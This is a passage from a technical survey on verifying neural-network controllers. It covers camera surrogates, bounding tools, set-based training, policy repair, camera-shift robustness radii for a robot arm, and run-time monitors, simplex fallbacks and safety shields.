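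Halving the rate of braking decisions left only 7.4 percent of the cells undecided, but the car crashed from slightly more cells. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) likewise note that frequent decisions usually improve control but give the analysis more steps in which to accumulate error. They studied the taxiing aircraft with a controller that updates continuously. Around each cell, they replaced the network with a linear function plus an error interval, which ordinary reachability tools can handle.

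In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since used the same generator to settle the entire braking problem at 20 decisions per second, proving 6,536 cells safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs combined a forward analysis up to an intermediate step with a backward analysis from the collision, which showed that the states reached by that step could not lead to it in the remaining time. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, for a system with two state variables and tiny grey images.

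### Surrogates without random inputs

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces the camera. Geng and colleagues argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latent variables are harmful in a surrogate built for verification. The variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to real conditions, and a cautiously wide range of values produces images that the camera would never take. Their surrogate has no latent variables and turns each state into exactly one 96-by-96-pixel grayscale image.

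They train it with two losses. The first compares the generated image Î with the camera's image I pixel by pixel, and gives more weight to pixels that matter to the controller. To find these, they cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the action changes. A pixel's score is the average change over all patches that cover it. The second loss compares the actions directly, and the total is

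L = weighted image error + λ |C(Î) − C(I)|², with λ = 0.1.

The second loss was necessary. On the mountain car, a surrogate trained without it produced accurate images, but the car's trajectories were almost as far from the true ones as with a generative network. Raising λ above 1 hardly improves the actions and makes the images much worse, so the surrogate fits the controller instead of the camera. Even at λ = 0.1, the training depends on one particular controller, and the surrogate may be less accurate for a retrained one.

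Geng and colleagues tested the surrogate over 20 steps on four tasks. They measured safety by robustness, a score like those used in falsification, which is negative when a trajectory violates the property. For a box of starting states, the verifier returns an interval that contains the robustness of every trajectory. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the trajectories are either all safe or all unsafe, and a narrower interval is more likely to give such a result. The table compares the surrogate with a generative network that has two latent variables. The first two columns of numbers give the average difference between trajectories with the surrogate and with the original camera, as a share of the state range.

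| Task | Gap to camera, generative | Gap to camera, deterministic | Interval width, generative | Interval width, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (CartPole) | 5.49% | 0.80% | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Mountain car | 3.52% | 0.07% | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car | 5.26% | 4.45% | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The deterministic surrogate's intervals are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the generative network's, and it matches the camera more closely on every task. But narrower intervals are an advantage only if the camera produces one image per state. On a road where the light changes, the generative network's wider intervals may represent real variation, which a proof using the deterministic surrogate doesn't cover.

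Akinwande and colleagues make this objection and propose a compromise, a surrogate in which each latent variable is a physical quantity with a known range, such as a measure of lighting. The state fixes the geometry of the scene, while the latent variables adjust its brightness and colours. A proof covers every combination of conditions within these ranges, including conditions that change at every step. They train this surrogate on images alone, without using the controller's actions.

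Verification of a colour version of the braking task has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the other 1,825 still await analysis. This result uses a convolutional perception network in place of the benchmark's attention-based one. A separate test of about 10 hours on a graphics processor verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with the original. However, the original estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

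### Choosing a bounding tool

The choice of bounding method matters more for image-based networks than for small state-based ones. Geng and colleagues ran four tools on the same boxes with the deterministic surrogate.

| Tool | CartPole: interval width | CartPole: time per box | Braking: interval width | Braking: time per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.07 s | 1.960 | 0.13 s |
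| auto_LiRPA, forward and backward | 0.013 | 0.81 s | 0.624 | 1.9 s |
| CROWN | 0.010 | 53 s | 0.231 | 98 s |
| StarV (approximate star sets) | 0.010 | 894 s | 0.205 | 149 s |

CROWN is slow here because its backward passes must cover the image layer, which has 9,216 neurons. The auto_LiRPA setting in the second row avoids these passes by computing the intermediate ranges in a forward sweep. It loses little precision on CartPole. Its intervals for the braking car are almost three times as wide as CROWN's, but it can analyse about 50 smaller boxes in the time CROWN takes for one. Geng and colleagues chose this setting because covering a whole starting set takes thousands of calls.

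They also measured the sources of the remaining excess width by replacing the computed action range with one sampled from a dense grid. On average, the surrogate and controller together caused between 67 and 78 percent of it, and the plant's equations the rest. On the largest boxes, the surrogate and controller's share rose to between 83 and 96 percent.

### Splitting a cell by its effect on the actions

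A cell can stay undecided for two reasons, and each calls for a different split. Some cells contain both starting states that satisfy the property and starting states that violate it, so no bound, however tight, can decide the whole cell. In other cells, every state has the same outcome, but the bounds are too loose to show it.

The verifier's result doesn't show which case applies, so Geng and colleagues first simulate 1,000 trajectories with the surrogate. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested starting states, with an estimate of the uncertainty. If the predicted robustness changes sign within an undecided cell, they treat the cell as straddling the boundary and split it along the dimension in which predicted robustness varies most.

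They treat every other undecided cell as loose. For each dimension d, they cut the cell in half, simulate one trajectory from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the two sequences of actions:

S_d = Σₜ |uₜ⁽¹⁾ − uₜ⁽²⁾|.

They then make the cut with the largest S_d, because separating states that lead to different actions should narrow each half's action range the most.

In CartPole, the cart's velocity shows why this requires whole trajectories. A single image doesn't show the velocity, so the current action doesn't depend on it, and the property, which limits the pole's angle, hardly does. But the velocity determines where the cart will be in the next images, and so affects all later actions. The action-guided rule made 34 percent of its cuts along the velocity dimension, compared with 6 percent for a rule based only on predicted robustness.

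The next table gives the share of the starting set still undecided at the time limit, which was 800 seconds for the first two tasks and 400 for the others. CartPole and the braking car each had four uncertain quantities, which for the braking car included brake strength and the deceleration without braking.

| Splitting rule | CartPole | Braking | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every dimension | 21.88% | 80.55% | 20.44% | 1.01% |
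| Cut the widest dimension | 17.94% | 76.39% | 12.64% | 1.01% |
| Cut where predicted robustness varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% | 4.29% | 1.01% |
| Cut where the current action is most sensitive | 86.11% | 83.25% | 7.85% | 1.01% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% | 55.55% | 4.31% | 1.01% |

The rule helps most when the starting set includes quantities that only affect later images. With two state variables, it does no better than the best simpler rule. Even with the rule, more than half of the braking set remains undecided. A poor statistical model can waste time but can't cause a false proof, because the sound bounds determine the result for each cell.

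### From the surrogate to the real camera

All the surrogate proofs concern a closed loop in which a learned model replaces the camera. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The gaps were 0.07 to 0.8 percent on three of Geng and colleagues' tasks and 4.45 percent on the braking car, but these are averages over 20 starting states, so they don't bound the worst case. The original cameras in these tests were also simulated.

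One way to extend a proof from the surrogate to the real camera is to bound the difference between the actions the controller takes on their images. If that difference is at most ε for every state in the region, we can enlarge the surrogate's action set by ε on each side and check the plant against the larger set, as with rounding errors. On the mountain car, where actions lie between −1 and 1, the average difference was 0.018. But the proof requires a bound on the largest difference over all states and conditions, which a finite set of photographs cannot establish.

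Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the distance between the real and surrogate trajectories instead. If the surrogate satisfies the property by a margin larger than this bound, the real system satisfies it too, with the stated probability. Conformal calibration on recorded runs of the real system could provide such a bound, but only for conditions like those in those runs.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check for new conditions. It models a vision-based system as transitions between 576 tiles, with a range of possible probabilities for each transition, and verifies safety on this model. It then uses data from the deployment environment to test whether the system still conforms to the model. If it doesn't, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

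### Bounding the estimation error instead

Many vision systems first estimate the state from the image and then pass the estimate to a controller. A proof can then replace the images with an assumed bound on the estimate's error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as x + e, where x is the true state and each component of the error e stays within a given bound. For each x, they compute all the actions the controller could take across the box of possible estimates around x. The plant must stay safe under all of these actions.

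In the two-neuron loop, if the estimation error is at most 0.2, the action at x lies between −x − 0.2 and −x + 0.2. The next state, x + 0.5u, lies within 0.1 of x/2, so the cart still stays in [−1, 1].

Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for the plant's half of the proof. This method works backwards in time over a grid of states to compute how close to failure the worst combination of errors could bring the system from each state. In a test with a rover and one obstacle, the star-set tool NNV produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The grid limits the method to a few state variables, and a strict proof would also have to account for the numerical error between grid points.

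For the taxiing aircraft, the error bounds came from a test set of simulated runway images. An aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the bounds cover up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent the original controller fails, but other settings of its two steering parameters remain safe. If errors in different images were independent, a run of 100 images would include at least one error outside the 99.68 percent bounds about 27 percent of the time, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

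The approach also handles errors that grow over time. In another test, a rover drives in the dark, and the error in its position estimate grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues bounded the actions of the rover's neural controller with α,β-CROWN and calculated how long the rover could safely drive from each state before it needed light.

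A single error bound for all states can be pessimistic, because a perception network may be accurate near the centre of a runway and poor at its edges. A surrogate can represent that difference. But the error bound doesn't require a model of the images, and engineers can measure the error directly on real images if they have another way to determine the true state.

Ladner and colleagues show how geometry could provide the bound without statistics. They take one image of a known target, discard every box of camera positions and angles that could not have produced it, and shrink the boxes that remain. On 138 real photographs of a road sign, the remaining boxes always contained the true position and angle. After basic noise removal, they filled 1.17 percent of the search space on average and took about two seconds to compute. The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible, that the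 camera detects its edges reliably, and that noise affects at most 1 percent of the pixels.

Policies that map images directly to actions, like those of Geng and colleagues, produce no state estimate, so there is no estimation error to bound. Huang and colleagues extend this line of work from bounding the camera's position and angle to bounding the policy's actions.

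## Training and repairing policies so that their action sets can be verified

Ordinary training does not optimize a policy to be easy to verify. Reinforcement learning scores the actions a policy takes in the states it visits, and imitation learning compares the policy's actions with an expert's. The enclosure of the action set computed from the network's weights could be ten times too wide without changing either score.

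Adding two neurons to the policy in the two-neuron loop shows how this can happen. For any number k ≥ 0, let

u = (1 + k)(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)) + k(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)),

where each ReLU is a separate neuron. The terms with k cancel, so u = −x as before, and no reward can distinguish k = 0 from k = 10. But the zonotope adds an error for each neuron in proportion to its weight, and these errors don't cancel. On [−1, 1] the zonotope gives actions within ±(1.5 + k), which is ±1.5 for the original policy and ±11.5 for k = 10.

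The remedy is to add the width of the enclosure to the training loss. Here, the half-width grows by 1 for every unit of k, so gradient descent lowers k to 0 without changing any of the policy's actions.

The same penalty weakens reactions the task needs. The policy u = −ax, built from the original two neurons, has a half-width of 1.5a. Suppose the task loss is ½(a − 1)², so a = 1 is ideal, and we add 0.1 times the half-width. The total is smallest at a = 0.85, and the cart then keeps 57.5 percent of its distance from the centre at each step instead of 50 percent. If we raise the weight to 2/3, the best choice is a = 0, which makes the action set perfectly tight but means the policy never moves the cart.

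### Penalising the whole set or its worst point

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed such a loss for classifiers. They surround each training input with a box of half-width ε and pass it through the network as a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. The loss is

(1 − τ) × (ordinary loss at c) + (τ/ε) × ‖G‖/n,

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, n is the number of outputs, and τ sets the balance between accuracy and width. Dividing by ε measures the width of the output relative to that of the input. For the policy −ax on a small box that doesn't contain 0, this ratio is simply a, the strength of the policy's reaction.

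The zonotope's centre receives the ordinary gradient. Each generator receives a gradient proportional to itself, so a training step shortens it and pulls every point of the output set towards the centre. The gradient also passes through the zonotope approximation of ReLU, whose error depends on each neuron's input range. Training can therefore shrink both the true output set and the extra width that the approximation adds.

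Adversarial training instead uses an attack to search the box for the input with the highest loss, and penalises only the output there. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves an input in the direction that increases the loss and brings it back whenever it leaves the box. In the example with k = 10, this would leave the enclosure at ±11.5, because the network outputs exactly −x and the attack finds the same worst point for every k. Koller and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but remain hard to verify, because the approximation errors are still large.

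An advantage of adversarial training is that it never penalises outputs that the enclosure contains but the policy cannot produce, so it doesn't weaken a policy just to make it easier to verify. A verifier can later remove much of the enclosure's looseness by splitting the input region. Koller and colleagues want to avoid splitting, because its running time can grow exponentially, and to verify the network in a single pass.

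### Set-based reinforcement learning

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to control. The method builds on a standard algorithm in which an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates the future reward. At each step, it surrounds the observed state with a box that represents sensor noise and other uncertainty, then computes a set that encloses the actor's possible actions. The system executes the action at the centre of this set. Training moves the centre towards actions with higher estimated reward and shrinks the set by penalising the logarithm of its width. A variant that needs more computation also passes the sets through the critic and penalises the spread of its estimates.

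Wendl and colleagues tested actors with two layers of 64 and 32 neurons on tasks such as stabilising a pendulum and steering around an obstacle. They used CORA to compute a guaranteed reward, which is a lower bound on the total reward for every perturbation up to a given size. The set-trained policies could be verified for perturbations up to nine times as large as the other policies could. Two of the three adversarial methods beat standard training under their own attacks, but none of the three improved the guaranteed reward.

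The table shows how long four tools took to verify policies for the obstacle task.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4.5 s |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903 s |

CORA uses zonotopes, as the training does, which may explain part of its large gain. But the other tools, which use different sets, also gave better results, so the training did more than adapt the policy to one tool.

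On this task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the standard method, 4.4 seconds with a penalty on the actions alone, and 12.4 seconds when the sets also passed through the critic. Policies trained with the action penalty did best under large perturbations but could do worse than standard policies under small perturbations or none. One quadrotor, for example, moved more slowly and reached its target height later, much like the cart with a = 0.85.

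Set-based training doesn't guarantee a safe policy, so the policy must still be verified afterward. No current tool could verify the policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so Wendl and colleagues could test it only with attacks.

### Penalising the reachable states

A penalty on the action set needs no plant model, so it also works when the plant is a black box. But it penalises all extra actions equally, including harmless ones, such as those that only pushed the cart back towards the centre. If the plant's equations are known, training can penalise the size of the state sets instead.

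In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train a policy entirely on such sets, without a reward from the environment. After every update, they use CROWN to compute a box of reachable states for each time step. The loss combines the boxes' distance from the goal, their overlap with the goal and obstacles, and their volume. They call the verification relaxed because it uses fast, loose bounds instead of an exact method.

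In one test, a simple vehicle had to pass two obstacles in 24 steps. With a small neural policy, all the computed boxes avoided the obstacles. A linear policy trained with the same loss avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but its boxes touched one of them, so CROWN could not prove it safe.

Another test compared a weight of 4 on the volume with a weight of 0.05. The two policies behaved almost identically and had almost the same true reachable sets, but the bounds were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger weight. As with k in the example, much of the looseness came from how the parameters represented the policy rather than from its behavior.

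Chaudhury and colleagues can also train for an invariant, by penalising the change from each box to the next late in the run. In their example, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box once it is inside. Zhou and Tripakis had to supply such a set by hand. The step-22 box measured about 5.5 by 1, around a goal region of 1 by 1, so the result proves only that the vehicle stays near the goal.

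Training becomes harder over longer horizons because an untrained policy can produce enormous state sets, which make the gradients unstable. Shen and Chou, who built DiffReach, therefore begin with one step and gradually lengthen the horizon. They also start with a larger set of initial states and shrink it to the intended size. Their penalty is log(1 + V), where V is the sum of the widths of all the boxes. Summing the widths avoids a weakness of volume, which is zero whenever one side of a box has no width, however long the others are. On a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a block, their training produced much smaller sets with only slightly worse performance.

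Another approach works backwards from the target. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, start with a planned path and compute a set of states around each point on it. From every state in one set, some permitted action leads into the next set despite disturbances. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. The network may not choose a safe action even when one exists, so they check the trained controller statistically on a model of a car. Because the sets are fixed in advance, a network verifier could in principle check each step separately, as Ivanov and colleagues did with track segments.

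### Repairing a policy that fails verification

Retraining a policy that fails verification may fix the failure but introduce new ones elsewhere, because it changes the whole policy. Changing only the actions that cause the failure would be safer, but these may come several steps before the violation.

Suppose a car is 5.5 metres from a wall and moves 3 metres per step. Each time it brakes, its speed drops by 1 metre per step before it moves. If the policy coasts for one step, the car is 2.5 metres from the wall. Braking then leaves it 0.5 metres away, moving at 2 metres per step. Even if it brakes again, it moves 1 metre in the next step and hits the wall, so no repair at the last two decisions can prevent the crash. If the car starts braking at 5.5 metres instead, it stops 2.5 metres from the wall.

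*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a November 2026 paper by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, automates this search. Its method, ReachECO, requires a policy that takes a single action throughout each cell, as Tian and colleagues' policies do, so a change in one cell leaves the others untouched. It works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward in time until one of them may lead to an unsafe state.
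2. Look for another action that keeps this box safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the earlier box safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the requirements found so far hold, while keeping the policy close to the original.
5. Continue the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

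ReachECO also stores states from which it has shown that no available action prevents a violation, so that it can avoid them in later searches.

Kresse and colleagues prove that, given a sound plant model, every policy ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon, and that the procedure always ends. If it tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever its bounds are tight enough to prove that repair safe, but there are usually too many actions to try them all.

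In a cruise-control test, ReachECO was given only the requirement that the car not hit the one ahead, and full braking was the only alternative action it tried. It repaired five controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for unlimited time, changing 12.6 percent of the cells on average. When it was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable, and could try other actions, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 percent. The repairs did not reduce performance in this test, as the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

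Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on the failures also led to a proof, but changed 97 percent of the cells. Kresse and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that accounted for the safety requirement, but after 200,000 further steps, none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test.

They also trained three controllers for the spacecraft-docking task from the annual tool comparison. ReachECO proved all three safe until the spacecraft docks. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total.

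In a third task, a car's controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells contained rare failures or whether the bounds were too loose. A repair can therefore change a policy that was already safe, but changing only 39 cells is worthwhile to get a proof.

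The tests involved only a few state variables, and long searches require a lot of computation. On a smaller version of the cruise-control problem, verification and repair took 163 seconds without a record of the hopeless states, 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded them during the run, and 3 seconds when it started with a record of them.

### A robot arm with a shifted camera

All of these methods assume that the whole policy is small enough to pass sets through, but policies that control a robot arm from camera images are usually too large. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues therefore split the policy, sampling the response of the large image encoder and using set-based training only for the small network after it. They study how much the robot's actions can change if its fixed camera shifts slightly, for instance because its mount moves or expands with heat.

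The robot has a fixed camera and another on its wrist. A standard image network turns each image into 512 numbers, and a linear layer reduces the combined 1,024 numbers to 32. These 32 numbers are the interface between the encoder and the downstream policy, which also receives the arm's position and a description of the task. Huang and colleagues freeze everything up to the interface, so that later training can't change how the encoder maps images to the 32 numbers.

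They then measure that response on 180 stored states. For each state, they move the fixed camera by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in each direction and record the largest change in any of the 32 numbers. Conformal calibration on 120 of these states gives a 95 percent threshold of 0.240, and the other 60 serve as a test. The interface set is a box that extends 0.240 on either side of each of the 32 numbers.

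Huang and colleagues propagate this box through the downstream policy as a zonotope. The policy outputs ten actions at once, each with six movement coordinates and a gripper command. To keep the enclosure tight, they replaced the smooth activations with ReLU and layer normalisation with batch normalisation. One part of the policy adds a network's output to its input, just as the cart's plant adds half the action to the state. The zonotope uses the same variables for both terms, which avoids counting the uncertainty twice.

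The training loss compares the width of the resulting enclosure with a target:

imitation loss + λ × max(0, ρ − target).

Here ρ is the largest half-width of any output, in the robot's units, divided by the size of the original block of actions. Training raises λ while the width is above the target and lowers λ when the width is below it. Once the width meets the target, the penalty is zero and only the imitation loss remains.

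### From the enclosure's width to a radius

After training, Huang and colleagues measure how much camera shifts change the policy's actions across 200 rollout initialisations, each a different starting arrangement of the task. For each initialisation, they draw one random camera position and run the policy on 16 stored states, with both the original camera and the shifted one. The score is the largest change in any movement coordinate across the 16 states. The 99 percent radius is the 199th smallest of the 200 scores. For a new initialisation and a new random camera position, the score stays within this radius with probability at least 99 percent.

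A bound links this radius to the width that training reduces. Suppose the camera shift changes none of the 32 numbers by more than r. We pass a box of half-width r through the policy and get an enclosure with centre c and generators G. The shifted output a′ⱼ lies within the enclosure's half-width of cⱼ, and cⱼ may itself differ from the original output aⱼ. Therefore

sⱼ|a′ⱼ − aⱼ| ≤ sⱼ(|cⱼ − aⱼ| + Σₖ|Gⱼₖ|),

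where sⱼ converts the network's output into the robot's units. Let U be the largest value of the right-hand side over all movement coordinates, time steps and states of the rollout. Then S ≤ U. If the shift exceeds r with a probability of at most γ, then for any limit u,

Pr[S > u] ≤ γ + Pr[U > u].

A fixed r of 0.240 covered between 76 and 100 percent of the test rollouts, depending on the training run. Coverage can fall below 95 percent because the threshold applies to single states, while a rollout counts as covered only if all 16 of its states are. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by also measuring r separately for each state and camera position. S is then never larger than U, so a radius calibrated on U is at least as large as one calibrated on S.

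The median radius calibrated on U was about 1.9 for the set-trained policies, 687 for adversarial training, and 950 for the other two methods in the comparison. Set-based training thus reduced the provable bound by a factor of several hundred, but the bound is still 17 times the directly measured radius of 0.111.

### Results on one task and on ten

The main comparison used a simulated task in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. All four methods further trained the same policy on the same data. Plain fine-tuning only imitates the recorded actions. Consistency training also rewards similar actions for the original and shifted images, and adversarial training penalises the largest change that PGD finds inside the interface set. A policy counted as valid only if it succeeded in at least 85 percent of runs with the original camera and with the shifted one.

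The table shows the 99 percent radius for three training runs. The last column gives the width of the enclosure divided by the largest change that a strong attack found inside the same set.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median | Enclosure / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 933 |
| Consistency | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 | 935 |
| Adversarial | 0.173 (invalid) | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 1,224 |
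| Set-based | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 16 |

Set-based training gave the smallest radius in every run. On 100 new initialisations, between 99 and 100 percent of the changes stayed within the radius. The adversarially trained policy from the first run did not meet the success threshold. In the other two runs, adversarial training gave a radius 1.22 and 1.48 times that of set-based training. The methods differ far more in the last column, as the example with k would suggest. Adversarial training made the policy less sensitive to the camera but left its enclosure too loose to be useful.

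In another test with new starting positions, the set-trained policies succeeded in 86 to 98 percent of runs. The 32-number interface was essential to this result. When Huang and colleagues applied the same training directly to the 1,024 numbers, the best policy succeeded in only half its runs, and policies with tighter width targets never succeeded.

The results on ten tasks are less clear. The baseline, a policy trained on slightly rotated and shifted images, typically had twice the radius of the set-trained policy. The set-trained policy met the success threshold on three tasks and the baseline on one. But on two other tasks, the baseline was one success short under one of the two conditions, with 42 successes in 50 runs. With a threshold of 80 percent, both policies would pass on three tasks. With 70 percent, the baseline would pass on four and the set-trained policy still on three.

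Across all ten tasks, average success with the original camera fell from 67 percent for the baseline to 59 percent with set-based training. On a task with soup and sauce, set-based training reduced the radius from 0.132 to 0.048 but also reduced success from 60 to 30 percent, so a smaller radius alone doesn't show that a policy has improved. On the bowl task, the radius with set-based training was slightly larger than the baseline's in this comparison, at 0.293 against 0.250.

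### What the radius covers

The guarantee applies to camera positions drawn at random, with each angle within 1 degree and each displacement within 1 millimetre of the original. It doesn't cover the worst position in that range, or any position outside it. It also holds only on average over the random draws, so some scenes or camera positions may exceed the radius much more often than 1 percent of the time.

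The 16 states for each initialisation come from stored rollouts of two reference policies, recorded with the original camera. With a shifted camera, the arm may gradually drift into states that these rollouts never visited, and the calibration does not measure how much the actions change in those states.

Most importantly, the radius bounds how much the action can change, but it does not guarantee that the arm avoids a collision. The original actions may already be unsafe, and small changes can add up over many steps. The radius also does not cover the gripper command. A safety proof would still need to analyze how the plant responds to the policy's actions, which requires a model or simulator of the arm, the objects and their contacts.

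Huang and colleagues point out that a deterministic bound on the 32 numbers, computed from camera positions, would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee. Geometric methods can already bound the images of simple scenes, but those bounds would have to pass through the large image encoder, a computation the 32-number interface was designed to avoid.

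## Enforcing the proof's assumptions while the controller runs

A proof completed before deployment applies only while the real system satisfies its assumptions. The table lists the main assumptions, with an example of how each can fail and a way to detect the failure while the system runs.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Check at run time |
|---|---|---|
| The state stays in the analysed region | A gust pushes the vehicle outside every verified cell | Look up the measured state in the list of cells |
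| The plant model is accurate within a stated error | Brakes wear, or the load gets heavier | Compare each measured state with the model's prediction |
| Sensor errors stay within a bound | A laser scanner slips out of alignment | Compare independent sensors |
| Conditions resemble the recorded samples | Snow falls, but all recordings come from dry roads | Count how often new runs exceed the calibrated threshold |

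Most proofs also assume that no new obstacles appear and that every action arrives on time.

### Checking the state, the model and the sensors

The offline proof produces a list of cells, each with a set of possible actions. At run time, a monitor can check that the measured state lies in one of the cells, allowing for sensor error, and that the network's action lies in that cell's set. The second step of the split proof has already shown that every such pair of state and action leads back into the invariant, so the monitor doesn't need to calculate the motion. Checking the action also catches faults that an analysis of the weights can't cover, such as corrupted memory.

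To check the plant model, take the cart from the two-neuron loop with wind of up to 0.1 per step and a position sensor that is off by at most 0.02. If y and y′ are the readings before and after a step, the monitor computes

r = y′ − y − 0.5u.

While both limits hold, r stays between −0.14 and 0.14, because the wind contributes up to 0.1 and each of the two readings up to 0.02. If r is 0.2, the wind or the sensor has exceeded its limit, though r doesn't show which. The four-cell proof shows that the cart stays between −0.76 and 0.76 before the wind acts, so a wind of 0.15 would exceed the assumed limit without pushing the cart out of [−1, 1].

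A small r is weaker evidence because a constant sensor error cancels out of it. If the sensor always reads 0.5 too high, the policy steers the reading to zero, which leaves the cart near −0.5, and the monitor raises no alarm. Detecting the offset would require an independent position measurement.

Changes in operating conditions take longer to detect. Suppose a threshold is calibrated so that 1 percent of runs exceed it. About five of the next 500 runs should then exceed it. If 15 do, conditions have almost certainly changed, but the system has already completed those 500 runs.

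### Switching to a simpler controller

When a check fails, another controller has to take over. The simplex architecture keeps a simpler, trusted controller ready for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes when to switch to the trusted controller and when the system is safe and stable enough to switch back.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. A network with 128 hidden neurons keeps the pole upright. The fallback controller multiplies two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers and adds the results. It can recover only from states that are not too far from upright, and the team approximates this region by an ellipsoid,

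xᵀPx < 1,

where x is the deviation from upright and P is a fixed matrix.

A monitor checks this condition every 2 milliseconds and switches to the fallback when the value reaches 1. The network regains control only when the value drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pole towards instability, and the fallback brought it back. Calculating the value took less than 0.4 microseconds, while sending the state to the network and getting an action back took up to 4 milliseconds.

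The monitor also checks that the network's actions arrive on time. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the fallback run under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. This isolation protects the monitor and the fallback from crashes and cyberattacks on the Linux side.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad action could take the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback can't recover, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. They left this test out to save computing time, and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recovery region. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no state from which the fallback failed, though sampling can't guarantee that none exists.

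### Replacing one action at a time

An action filter, or shield, leaves the network in control and replaces only its unsafe actions, often with the nearest safe action.

Without wind, the cart stays in [−1, 1] if the action lies between −2 − 2x and 2 − 2x. At x = 0.9 the upper limit is 0.2. If a faulty network outputs 1, which would move the cart to 1.4, the filter lowers the action to 0.2 and the cart stops at 1.

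A barrier function makes the filter intervene earlier. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how quickly h can fall. For the right edge of the track, let h = 1 − x and suppose h may lose at most half its value per step. At x = 0.9, h is 0.1 and must be at least 0.05 after the next step. The cart can therefore move no further than x = 0.95, and the largest permitted action is 0.1.

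In their work on the water drone, Marzari and colleagues use the barrier function

h = |p − q|² − d²,

where p is the robot's position, q is the obstacle's position and d is a safe distance. In continuous time, the condition is ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where the number α sets how quickly h may fall. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change in forward and turning speed that satisfies this condition.

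They also tested the filter on a real Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. Collisions fell from 24.9 percent to zero, and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 percent. These averages come from only ten trajectories, so the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### When there is no safe action

Sometimes every available action leads to a violation. For example, a car that coasts towards a wall for one step too many can no longer brake in time. A filter that checks only the next position allows that step, because the car is still clear of the wall after it. To reject the step, the filter needs an invariant set over speed and distance, in which every state has an action that keeps the car in the set.

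Safety rules can also conflict. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that navigates with laser distance readings. One rule forbids collisions, and another forbids returning to a place within a set number of steps, to keep the robot from going in circles. In a dead end, such rules could together forbid every move.

Kim and colleagues check before deployment that, for every possible reading and history, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If the check fails, engineers have to change the rules or the system. The check requires a deterministic model of the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety.

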